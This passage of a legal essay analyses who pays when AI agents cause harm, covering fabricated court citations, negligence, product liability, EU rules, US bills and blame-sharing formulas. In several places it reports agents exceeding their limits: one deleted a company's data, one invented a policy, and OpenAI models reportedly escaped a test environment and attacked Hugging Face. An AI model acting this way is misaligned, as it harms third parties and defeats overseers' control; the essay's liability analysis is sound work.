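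The High Court was more forgiving when people had relied on a human expert. It found no fault with a paralegal at the law centre, who had passed every query to the barrister or to her supervising solicitor and done what they told her. The solicitor had never routinely checked barristers' citations, but the High Court referred him to his regulator mainly because he responded inadequately after the council told him the cases did not exist, and because he may not have made sure that the barrister was competent to do the work.

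An agent might one day earn the trust that solicitors place in barristers. The High Court based the duty to check partly on its finding that free AI tools were "not capable of conducting reliable legal research", and that description is becoming outdated. But its comparison with a trainee does not depend on the tools being bad, because a lawyer must answer for even an excellent trainee's work. Better agents might reduce how much checking is reasonable, but the lawyer would still have to answer for the result.

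The way lawyers check an agent's work is already changing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that checks whether a case exists by matching its citation against more than 18 million others. The service cannot check whether a real case supports the argument, which takes careful reading, or whether the agent has left out the client's best point, which takes a lawyer who knows the client. Under Hand's formula, skipping the first check is almost always negligent. How long a lawyer should spend on the other two depends on how often agents make such mistakes and how much is at stake.

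### How many cases, and what they cost

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected or confirmed cases by late October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

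New cases seem to be falling. Charlotin's database lists 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the first part of the fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better models. Some of the fall may disappear, because he adds many cases late. The database now holds 944 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than it held at the end of 2025.

Most of these cases do not involve lawyers at all. Vaquill analysed the database's American entries on 12 October 2026:

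| American entries | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, by year (2023, 2024, 2025, 2026 so far) | 4, 14, 207, 361 |
| Lawyers who received a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyers' cases with a sum of money to pay | 158 |
| Median sum | $3,000 |
| Largest sum | $110,204 |

The largest sum came from a family dispute over a winery in Oregon. The lawyers had filed 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations over five months without checking them, and one of their clients may have helped produce them with AI (NWSidebar, 2026, *Parade of Horribles*). Some of the sums in the database include the other side's legal fees, so they are not all punishments.

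The figures do not measure how often lawyers rely on AI carelessly, because nobody knows how many invented citations go unnoticed. They also reflect more than the original mistake. One federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the document at the last minute and took responsibility anyway (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

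Sanctions follow blameworthiness more closely than compensation for negligence does. If the hotel owner apologises at once, people may blame her less, but she owes the guest just as much because his eyes are just as badly injured.

Courts expect less of people who have no lawyer. Keystone Law's *What does Ayinde tell us about the use of AI* quotes an English decision that excuses them for honestly misunderstanding what a case means, but not for citing fabricated cases, whether or not they used AI. This distinction is sensible because anyone can look up whether a case exists, while understanding it may take training.

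### When the person who relied is the one injured

Now suppose the hotel owner got the wrong dose from an agent on her chlorine supplier's website. Nobody was hurt, but she had to close the pool for two weeks and refund £6,000 to her guests. If the supplier is legally responsible for what its agent tells customers, she could claim for negligent misrepresentation. She would have to show that the supplier gave her false information in the course of its business without taking reasonable care, that she justifiably relied on it, and that she lost money as a result.

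Whether reliance is justifiable depends on what the particular person knew and could see. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, says that a buyer who was told a horse was sound cannot complain if the seller showed him the horse and it plainly had only one eye. But a land buyer may usually believe a seller who says that nobody else has a claim on the land, even if the buyer could have checked the public records across the street. In both examples the seller lies. Courts tend to expect more care from the buyer when the seller was only careless.

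The customers who believed the Cursor support bot when it described a nonexistent policy would have a fairly strong case on this point, because only Cursor could know its own policies and the email came from Cursor. The hotel owner's case is weaker because she had the correct dose in front of her. If Schwartz had sued ChatGPT's developer, his case would have been hopeless, because he had looked for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it.

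Careless reliance can also reduce a claim without defeating it. An English court could find the chlorine company negligent but reduce the owner's compensation because she ignored the label. Some American courts would do the same, and others would reject her claim altogether. The reduction makes sense when both sides could easily have prevented the loss. It would be harder to justify if the customer had no label to read and would have had to hire a chemist to check the agent's answer.

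Judges have begun to apply similar reasoning to lawyers whose opponents cite invented cases. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* reports that courts have criticised lawyers for failing to notice the fakes, and that in at least two cases judges refused them fees or relief. Lawyers should be looking up the cases in an opponent's brief anyway, so this is less harsh than it seems on people who did not create the problem.

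A person's own carelessness has less effect on what someone else owes to a third party than on what they owe to that person. Al-Haroun accepted responsibility for the invented cases, but the High Court held that this did not excuse his solicitor, whose duty was to the court. If Al-Haroun sued the solicitor for his own losses, however, the solicitor could point out that Al-Haroun had supplied the citations.

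### Errors that nobody predicted

English courts have generally required a defendant to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact way it comes about. So it would probably not help the hotel owner to object that she could not have foreseen this particular mistake, even if the agent had given correct doses for a year before misreading a decimal point in one test result.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. He won because it was foreseeable that a child would burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker let a cover slip into a bath of very hot liquid. A little later, an unexpected chemical reaction made the liquid erupt and burn a man standing nearby. He lost, although a splash was foreseeable.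 The decisions are hard to reconcile, because in both cases someone was burned after another person carelessly handled something hot. The outcomes depended on how broadly the judges described the danger.

The chlorine case resembles *Hughes*, since an overdose is an obvious danger however the agent arrives at it. Cases are harder to classify when the agent has wider access. Suppose the owner tells her agent to cut the cost of running the pool, and it cancels the hotel's fire alarm contract because the two services share a bill. If a fire then injures a guest, a judge who describes the risk broadly, as an agent cancelling the wrong thing, will find the harm foreseeable, while one who describes it narrowly, as pool maintenance leading to a fire, will not. The broad description is fairer when the owner gave the agent power over the alarm contract, because she ought to have considered what it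 could do with that power.

Even if the harm was foreseeable, the guest still has to identify a precaution she should have taken. This is easy when the answer was on a label she could have read. When an agent takes thousands of steps a week, Hand's formula would rarely require her to review every one, but it would require less burdensome precautions, such as limiting the agent's access. If she took those and the agent still injured the guest, she was not negligent and owes him nothing under this part of the law.

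In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents will harm other people. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) applies Matthias's responsibility gap to criminal law and proposes strict (no-fault) liability for users where a risk is common knowledge. A similar rule for compensation would help the injured guest, but it would also make the hotel owner pay for mistakes she could not have caught at a reasonable cost, even though the agent's developer can do much more than she can to make them rarer.

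## When the company behind the agent answers for its errors

The hotel owner in the chlorine case could have read the label. Suppose instead that a hotel chain lets an agent control the pumps that dose its pools. A software firm built the agent on a large AI company's model. One night the agent misreads a test result and adds ten times too much chlorine, which injures a guest's eyes the next morning. No human saw the dose, so the guest must seek compensation from the hotel chain, the software firm, or the AI company. He can argue that a company was itself careless, that it must answer for the agent as it would for an employee, or that the agent was a defective product.

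### The company's own carelessness

A negligence claim against a company has the same elements as one against a user, but the guest can point to earlier mistakes. The hotel chain may have set no upper limit on the dose. The software firm may have tested the agent too little or ignored reports of other overdoses. The AI company may have known that its model misreads decimal points and told nobody. These failures came weeks or months earlier, so it doesn't matter that no one could have stopped the pumps that night.

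Proof is the main difficulty. The guest has to identify a precaution that the company should have taken, but the company has the test results and logs that would help him do so. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior argues that courts can sometimes find fault without such records. If an automated car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone.

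Lawyers call this kind of inference *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), and it applies to accidents that rarely happen without carelessness. It probably covers a tenfold overdose, since a simple limit on the pumps would have prevented the error, but probably not a subtly wrong answer to a tax question, which even a carefully built agent sometimes gives.

Purely financial losses are as hard to recover from a company as from a user. The man who could not collect his rental car after the PocketOS deletion would therefore struggle to sue Cursor, however careless it had been.

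Contracts can also move the cost between companies. The software firm's terms may cap what it owes customers such as the hotel chain. The cap does not bind the guest, who never agreed to it, but the chain may have to pay him and be unable to recover the money from the firm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill that would void business-to-business contracts that pass a leading AI developer's liability on to others.

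### Treating the agent like an employee

If a human pool attendant had misread the test, the hotel chain would have to pay if the guest could prove that he was the chain's employee, was careless, and made the mistake in the course of his job. This is called vicarious liability, and it applies even if the chain had trained and supervised him well. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) argues for a similar rule for agents. He asks why a company would keep hiring human writers, lawyers or doctors if AI were cheaper and also freed it from liability for mistakes.

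The argument is good because the guest's injury is the same whether a person or an agent set the dose, and he had no say in the chain's decision to replace its attendant. But vicarious liability makes one legal person pay for another's wrong, and an agent is not a legal person, although a proposal such as the A-corp would change that. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which summarises American law on people who act for others, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A court would have to extend vicarious liability to agents by analogy. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), which attempts such an analysis for agents built on language models, describes the use of these ideas in AI as still at an early stage.

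The court would also have to decide what it means for an agent to be careless, which the legal scholar Ramakrishnan calls the baseline problem. Suppose that in a million doses, human attendants overdose a pool 100 times and the agent does so ten times, but the agent's mistakes are ones that no trained attendant would make. If the court compares each dose with what a competent attendant would have done, the chain is liable for all ten. If it compares the agent's overall record with a human's, the agent is never careless and the chain pays nothing. The first comparison is better for the guest and hardly unfair to the chain, which still pays for far fewer injuries than it did with human attendants.

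It is also unclear who the employer would be. Courts usually look for the party with the right to control how the work is done. The hotel chain tells the agent which pools to treat, the software firm decides how the agent reads a test, and the AI company trained the model and may be able to change it overnight. Temporary workers can raise the same question, but they don't usually have three possible employers.

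Finally, an employer is not normally liable when an employee abandons the job for personal reasons. The PocketOS agent was still trying to finish its task when it deleted the data, so a court could easily treat the deletion as part of the job. An agent that breaks into another company's computers is harder to classify. It has no personal affairs to pursue, but its owner can say that the break-in was nothing like the work it was given.

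### Treating the agent as a product

In a product liability claim, the guest has to prove that the agent is a product, that it was defective when it left its maker, and that the defect injured him. The three main kinds of defect in American law are manufacturing defects, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in a bottle, and the maker is liable however careful it was.

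Agents rarely have manufacturing defects, because each copy of the software is the one its maker meant to release. The guest would therefore have to argue that the design was defective. One mistake in 100,000 doses does not by itself make a product defective, and many American courts would expect him to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A limit on the dose is an obvious alternative. But when an agent makes a strange mistake in an unfamiliar situation, the claimant may have no alternative to propose except a better model, which perhaps nobody knew how to build.

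American courts have often hesitated to call software a product, but this may be changing. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a child's suicide. The court let the family's product liability claim go ahead because it concerned the design of the app and not the ideas the chatbot expressed. The ruling did not establish that the app was defective.

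In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). But calling a claim product liability does not always make it easier to win. Under the bill's text on congress.wiki, a claimant can win by proving that the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design, which a negligence claim already requires.

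Product liability law also fits badly when another company modifies the agent or when the developer uses it only internally. A deployer may rewrite an agent's instructions and connect it to new tools, and the developer can then argue that the deployer created the dangerous version. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, the developer would remain the manufacturer unless the deployer's changes were both substantial and unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan lists other uses that product liability does not easily cover, including a developer's internal use of its own model. The law may not cover someone hurt during an internal test, because the developer may not have supplied a product yet.

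### "The system acted on its own"

A company facing any of these claims may respond by blaming the agent. Air Canada tried a version of this defense before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

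Schneier quotes the airline's argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, but the wording is the tribunal's summary of that argument, which it called a remarkable submission. The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault. Moffatt did not need the law on liability for employees or products, because the company itself had given its customer wrong information.

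California has since banned the defence by statute. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that somebody else was at fault.

In practice the two kinds of argument overlap. The hotel chain could not argue in a Californian court that the agent, and not the chain, had overdosed the pool. But it could use much of the same evidence to argue that it had tested the agent for a year and had no reason to expect such a mistake. AB 316 removes an excuse but creates no new liability, so the guest still has to prove one of the three claims.

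Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar position on 25 September 2026. The FTC enforces consumer protection law. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson criticised companies for describing agents in human terms to escape liability. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

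The comparison suits an agent that does what its user asked. It is less helpful for PocketOS, where nobody told the agent to delete anything. It also supports blaming the tool's user more readily than its maker. In 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, partly because other people would be misusing the tool. His 2026 remarks show how the FTC may use its powers, but they do not bind a court, and they leave open how a developer and a deployer should divide the blame.

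### "Users could have checked"

In June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. Schneier reports that the court rejected the defences that users can check the summaries themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. It treated the summaries as Google's own words, "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

The defence is weakest when the person harmed is not the user. Google's summaries also falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and he is suing in Ontario. Readers who did not check other sources may have helped the falsehood spread, but MacIsaac could not make them check, so their carelessness does not excuse the company that published it.

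The defence is stronger when the user is the one harmed. Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why a customer should have to check one part of its website against another. This is consistent with the rule that careless reliance can reduce or defeat a claim, because Moffatt had no reason to think the link would contradict the answer, whereas a hotel owner who ignores the label on a drum of chlorine has had a much clearer warning.

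A general notice that AI can make mistakes should not be enough to protect a company, since otherwise every company would display one and stop worrying about accuracy. But companies cannot promise perfect answers. Schneier cites tests that found errors in about 10% of Google's summaries, and calculates that more than 5 trillion searches a year would produce 16,000 wrong summaries every second. This figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but even a tenth as many errors would be a serious problem for a company that had to answer for every harmful summary. Schneier accepts that the ruling could be devastating for the feature if it holds, and thinks that pressure to make such errors rare would be good for users and for people like MacIsaac.

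### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985, addresses several of these difficulties. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. Liability does not depend on fault, so a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that it took care.

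The hotel guest would sue the software firm as the manufacturer of the agent. He could also sue the AI company if its model was a defective component. His case would go like this:

1. He presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. The court can then order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. He has to prove that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses to disclose the evidence, if the agent broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
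3. He has to prove that the defect caused his injury. The court presumes this if the agent was defective and the injury is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
4. If the technology is so complex that he still faces excessive difficulty, he only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The court then presumes it.
5. The companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

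The directive also covers Matthias's example of the lift that changed its own settings. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it has to consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software, including updates, that the manufacturer still controls. It still has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. A developer of a new kind of agent would probably try to use this second defence, but it should fail if the developer knew that its agents sometimes misread numbers, even if it did not know which number they would misread next.

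The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but only for individuals. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and any data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses the data privately. PocketOS could not have used the directive to recover the cost of its deleted database. A tenant who loses her home because an agent gave her the wrong deadline might also get nothing, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. A company that only uses an agent, like the hotel chain, is not a manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the product.

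Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after that date, so the older rules will matter for years in cases involving agents already on sale. A country that misses the deadline leaves injured people worse off, because they generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people bringing fault-based claims prove that a careless company's AI had harmed them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The guest's negligence claim against the hotel chain therefore depends on each country's own law, without the presumptions that help him against the software firm.

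### When nobody intended the harm

Criminal law has a different gap, because many offences require intent. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that several of its models had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during internal testing (Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026)). The models had broken out of a controlled environment and acted without human direction, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

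The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. If an OpenAI employee had ordered the attack, prosecutors could have charged the employee, since people can commit crimes using software. But if no employee intended the attack, none meets the law's intent requirement, and the models cannot be defendants. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made this point to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

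Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that the problem goes beyond criminal law. He says an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and current law might leave nobody liable (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). That is too pessimistic for many incidents. Ohm told the senators that ordinary state law on compensation and the FTC's powers over unfair and deceptive practices could both reach AI companies (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI carelessly failed to contain its models. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so it could not pass the blame to a customer.

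Weil's warning is more convincing if the developer took reasonable care, because it could then cause serious damage to a stranger and owe nothing. A negligence claim would fail. Product liability would be doubtful, because OpenAI was using the models internally, and vicarious liability would require a court to treat the models as employees.

Two proposals in Congress would fill different parts of this gap. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would amend the hacking law to cover developers and "operators", the people or organisations that run an agent. Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The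 details of the Senate bill in the table come mainly from a Chinese-language account by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

| | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be liable | Developers and operators | Developers |
| Type of harm | Hacking | Harm caused by a developer's agents |
| Case against a developer | It lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking, and knew or should have known that its agent could hack | The agent caused harm, even if the developer took reasonable care |
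| Case against an operator | It knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking | None reported |
| Consequences | Criminal penalties and compensation | Compensation |
| Stage | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |

Neither proposal is law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and Murphy have introduced their bill. Trahan's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, called hers a discussion draft. The test for operators may also change or be simpler than it sounds, because Roll Call described Hawley's plan as making users liable for "reckless deployment".

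Under the Senate bill, Hugging Face and OpenAI would argue over whether OpenAI's containment was reasonable. Zweifel-Keegan thinks it was not, and calls the agents "improperly sandboxed", meaning not isolated well enough. Under Trahan's draft, Hugging Face would have to prove only that the agents had harmed it. The Senate bill would not help the hotel guest, because no hacking was involved, but he might be able to use Trahan's.

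The proposals also treat blame differently. Under the strict liability in Trahan's draft, even a careful developer would have to pay, without being found at fault, much as an employer is liable for a careless driver. The Senate bill requires fault, but apparently not much. A developer could face criminal punishment if it should have known about its agent's abilities and its safeguards were not reasonable, and Murphy has said that executives might go to prison. If ordinary carelessness is enough, the bill would allow punishment for less serious fault than Danaher would accept, and it could produce the scapegoats he worried about, especially after an attack that angers the public.

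## How blame is divided into shares

When several parties are at fault for one accident, a court has to decide how much each of them pays. Suppose the chlorine case happened in the United States. A hotel owner poured in the excessive dose an agent recommended without reading the label, and the guest she injured lost $100,000. The owner was careless, and so was the software company that offered her the agent, because it set no upper limit on the doses the agent could recommend. The guest noticed a strong smell of chlorine but dived in anyway. Computer scientists and economists have tried to calculate each party's share of an outcome like this, while American courts usually leave the percentages to a jury.

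### How much depended on each party

Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any one of the six could have changed the result. If she wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed it, although together they caused it. Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of responsibility as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this party. In the 6–5 election, k is 0 and each of the winner's voters scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before one more vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6. Anyone who did not help to cause the outcome scores 0.

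In the chlorine case, the agent's advice and the owner's decision to follow it were both necessary for the overdose, so each scores 1. Now suppose she consulted two agents, both gave her the same wrong dose, and she would have followed either one. Removing one agent's advice would prevent the overdose only if the other's were removed too, so k is 1 for each agent and each scores 1/2. The owner still scores 1, because the overdose would not have happened without her decision.

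An agent can score 1 without deserving any blame, because the formula measures only how much the outcome depended on what the agent did. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, which both affect whether someone acted wrongly.

### What each party believed

Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame adds knowledge. A party's degree of blame is the responsibility it should have expected to bear, given what it believed before it acted. Suppose the owner thought there was a 2% chance that the agent's dose would hurt someone. Her blame is then

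0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02

although her responsibility is still 1.

A firing squad of ten marksmen illustrates the difference between responsibility and blame. Only one marksman has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The man with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10. This measure of blame deals with moral luck, because the two charities with the same untested agent are equally to blame if they had the same beliefs about its risks.

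Judging blame by what a person believed works less well when the person never considered the risk. An owner who never considered that an agent could be wrong would score 0. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His blame is 0 if judged by what he believed, but high if judged by what he would have believed had he read the medical literature and taken the patient's blood pressure. Negligence law generally uses the second, objective standard. Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, also base blame on the knowledge one would expect each party to have. But someone must then decide whether the owner should have put the risk at 2% or 20%, and the two sides in a lawsuit would argue mostly about that.

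Chockler and Halpern also consider what people believe after the harm, which helps when nobody can tell what caused a particular injury. Joe sprays his cornfield with an insecticide that raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs Glenn $300, so the spraying costs him $30 on average. If Glenn does catch a cold, there is a one in three chance that he would have escaped it without the spraying, which suggests that Joe owes him $100. The same reasoning could apply to a clinic whose agent raised the rate of missed diagnoses from 2% to 3%. The clinic would pay every patient with a missed diagnosis a third of the loss. Courts, however, generally ask whether the agent more probably than not caused the particular patient's loss, and a one in three chance would get her nothing.

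### Turning scores into shares

These scores can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares. When the agent's advice and the owner's decision were both necessary, their responsibility scores add up to 2, and in the 6–5 election the voters' scores add up to 6. A court cannot use the scores directly to divide damages, because it cannot make people pay for the same injury more than once. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that Chockler and Halpern designed their scores for comparing one case with another, whereas dividing damages requires comparing the parties within a case.

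The Shapley value does produce shares. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains when people cooperate, and Friedenberg and Halpern use it to divide a group's blame in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019). They want the shares to add up to the blame of the whole group and to stay the same if the parties merely swap names. They also want a party's share to rise if it contributes more to the blame of every group it could belong to. For the owner and her two agents, the calculation goes like this:

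1. Imagine that nobody has made a mistake yet.
2. Add the three mistakes one at a time, and note whose mistake completes the conditions for an overdose.
3. Do this for all six possible orders.
4. Give each party the fraction of the orders in which its mistake was the decisive one.

The owner's mistake is decisive in four of the six orders, those where at least one agent has already given its advice. Each agent's advice is decisive in only one order, the one where it comes second, right after her mistake.

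| | Responsibility (Chockler and Halpern) | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| One agent: owner | 1 | 1/2 |
| One agent: agent | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two agents: owner | 1 | 2/3 |
| Two agents: each agent | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The owner's share goes up when she consults a second agent, even though hearing the same dose from both agents gave her better reason to believe it. This is because the calculation above divides only causation. A division of blame must also account for what each party knew.

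Requiring the shares to add up to the whole also has a drawback. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compares several ways to divide blame in a team. The Shapley value, whose shares do add up to the whole, fails one of the paper's conditions, which is roughly that performing better should not earn a party more blame. The paper proposes another rule, called average participation, that never blames anyone too much but can leave some of the blame unassigned. Suppose that two advisers each make a mistake that would have caused a harm on its own. The rule averages, over every possible group of advisers, how much of the harm the group could have prevented by acting correctly. Each adviser alone could have prevented none of it, while both together could have prevented all of it. The average over these three groups is 1/3, so each adviser gets 1/6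 of the blame and the other 2/3 is unassigned. A philosopher who believes in responsibility gaps might accept that remainder, but if compensation followed these shares, the injured person would bear 2/3 of the loss.

A simple Shapley division also doesn't reflect how much each party did. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100 pounds. The porch can hold 999 pounds, so it collapses. Both piles were necessary, so each person scores 1 under the definition (Chockler and Halpern give 1/2, apparently by mistake). The Shapley value therefore splits the blame equally, although most people would blame the first person more.

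A division of blame can give the parties different weights. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) show that a weighted Shapley value matches the method in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which first separates the parts of a loss that different people caused and then divides each part according to fault.

Suppose the chlorine does $60,000 of damage to the guest's eyes. He goes to a clinic, where a carelessly tested agent sends him home, and the delay does another $40,000 of damage. The hotel owner helped to cause the whole loss, because the guest would not have needed the clinic without her, but the clinic helped to cause only the last $40,000. If the owner and the clinic were equally at fault, they split that $40,000 evenly, so she pays $80,000 in total and the clinic pays $20,000. If the clinic was three times as much at fault, it pays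 three quarters of the $40,000, so she pays $70,000 and it pays $30,000. An ordinary Shapley value gives the first answer and a weighted one gives the second. The formula helps by keeping the clinic from paying for damage done before the guest arrived, but it can't determine whether the clinic was three times as much at fault or only twice.

### How much the human added

Douer and Meyer take a different approach in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). They use information theory to measure how much of what a human and a machine do together comes from the human. In a simple case, the measure is

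responsibility = H(action | machine's output) / H(action)

where H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The bottom of the fraction is how uncertain an observer would be about the final action, and the top is how uncertain the observer would still be after seeing what the machine recommended.

Suppose an agent recommends accepting half of a shop's refund requests and rejecting the other half, and a user follows 90% of each kind of recommendation. An observer who sees the recommendations can predict most but not all of her decisions, and her responsibility is 0.47. It falls to 0.08 if she follows 99% of the recommendations, and to 0 if she follows all of them.

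A number like 0.08 could help protect someone in a moral crumple zone, because it would show that her approval hardly affected what happened. But it would also protect a user who approves everything because she can't be bothered to read it. The hotel owner who pours in whatever dose the agent gives her scores 0 on this measure and 1 on Chockler and Halpern's. The 0 reflects that she added nothing to the agent's judgement, and the 1 that she could have stopped the overdose, but neither measure determines whether she should have stopped it.

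*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that records of who contributed what to a piece of work can reveal where an AI system influenced a decision, but can't determine who is responsible if the decision causes harm. The paper also cites research suggesting that AI systems have little influence on people's overall aims and more on small decisions, which people do not always notice. If so, a user who sincerely says that a plan was all her own may not realize that an AI system influenced the part that went wrong.

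### How courts turn fault into money

Suppose a jury finds the guest 10% at fault, the hotel owner 60% and the software company 30%. How much anyone pays depends on the state. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* explains the main rules, which cover two separate questions.

The first is how the guest's own fault affects his claim. Under comparative negligence, he loses his own 10% and can recover $90,000. Under contributory negligence, which a few states still use, he recovers nothing, because any fault on his part bars his claim. Many states take a middle position and bar his claim only if his share reaches 50% or 51%.

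The second question is whether one defendant has to cover another's share. Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, the owner owes $60,000 and the company owes $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the guest can collect the full $90,000 from either of them, and the one who pays can usually try to recover the other's share. Under a compromise between the two, only a defendant with most of the fault can owe the full amount.

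| Rules | Most the owner can owe | Most the company can owe | Guest gets if both can pay | Guest gets if the owner has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence, several liability | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability from 51% fault | $90,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
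| Contributory negligence, either kind of liability | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The choice between several and joint liability matters a great deal to the guest if the owner can't pay, which is common when the user is an individual and the deployer is a company. If both defendants can pay, the choice makes no difference to the guest. The 51% compromise doesn't help the guest when the owner is broke, because the owner is the defendant who has to cover everything.

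Some courts redistribute a share that nobody can collect. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California court raised two solvent parties' shares of the fault from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. If a court did the same with the owner's 60%, the guest's share would rise from 10% to 25% and the company's from 30% to 75%, so the guest would collect $75,000.

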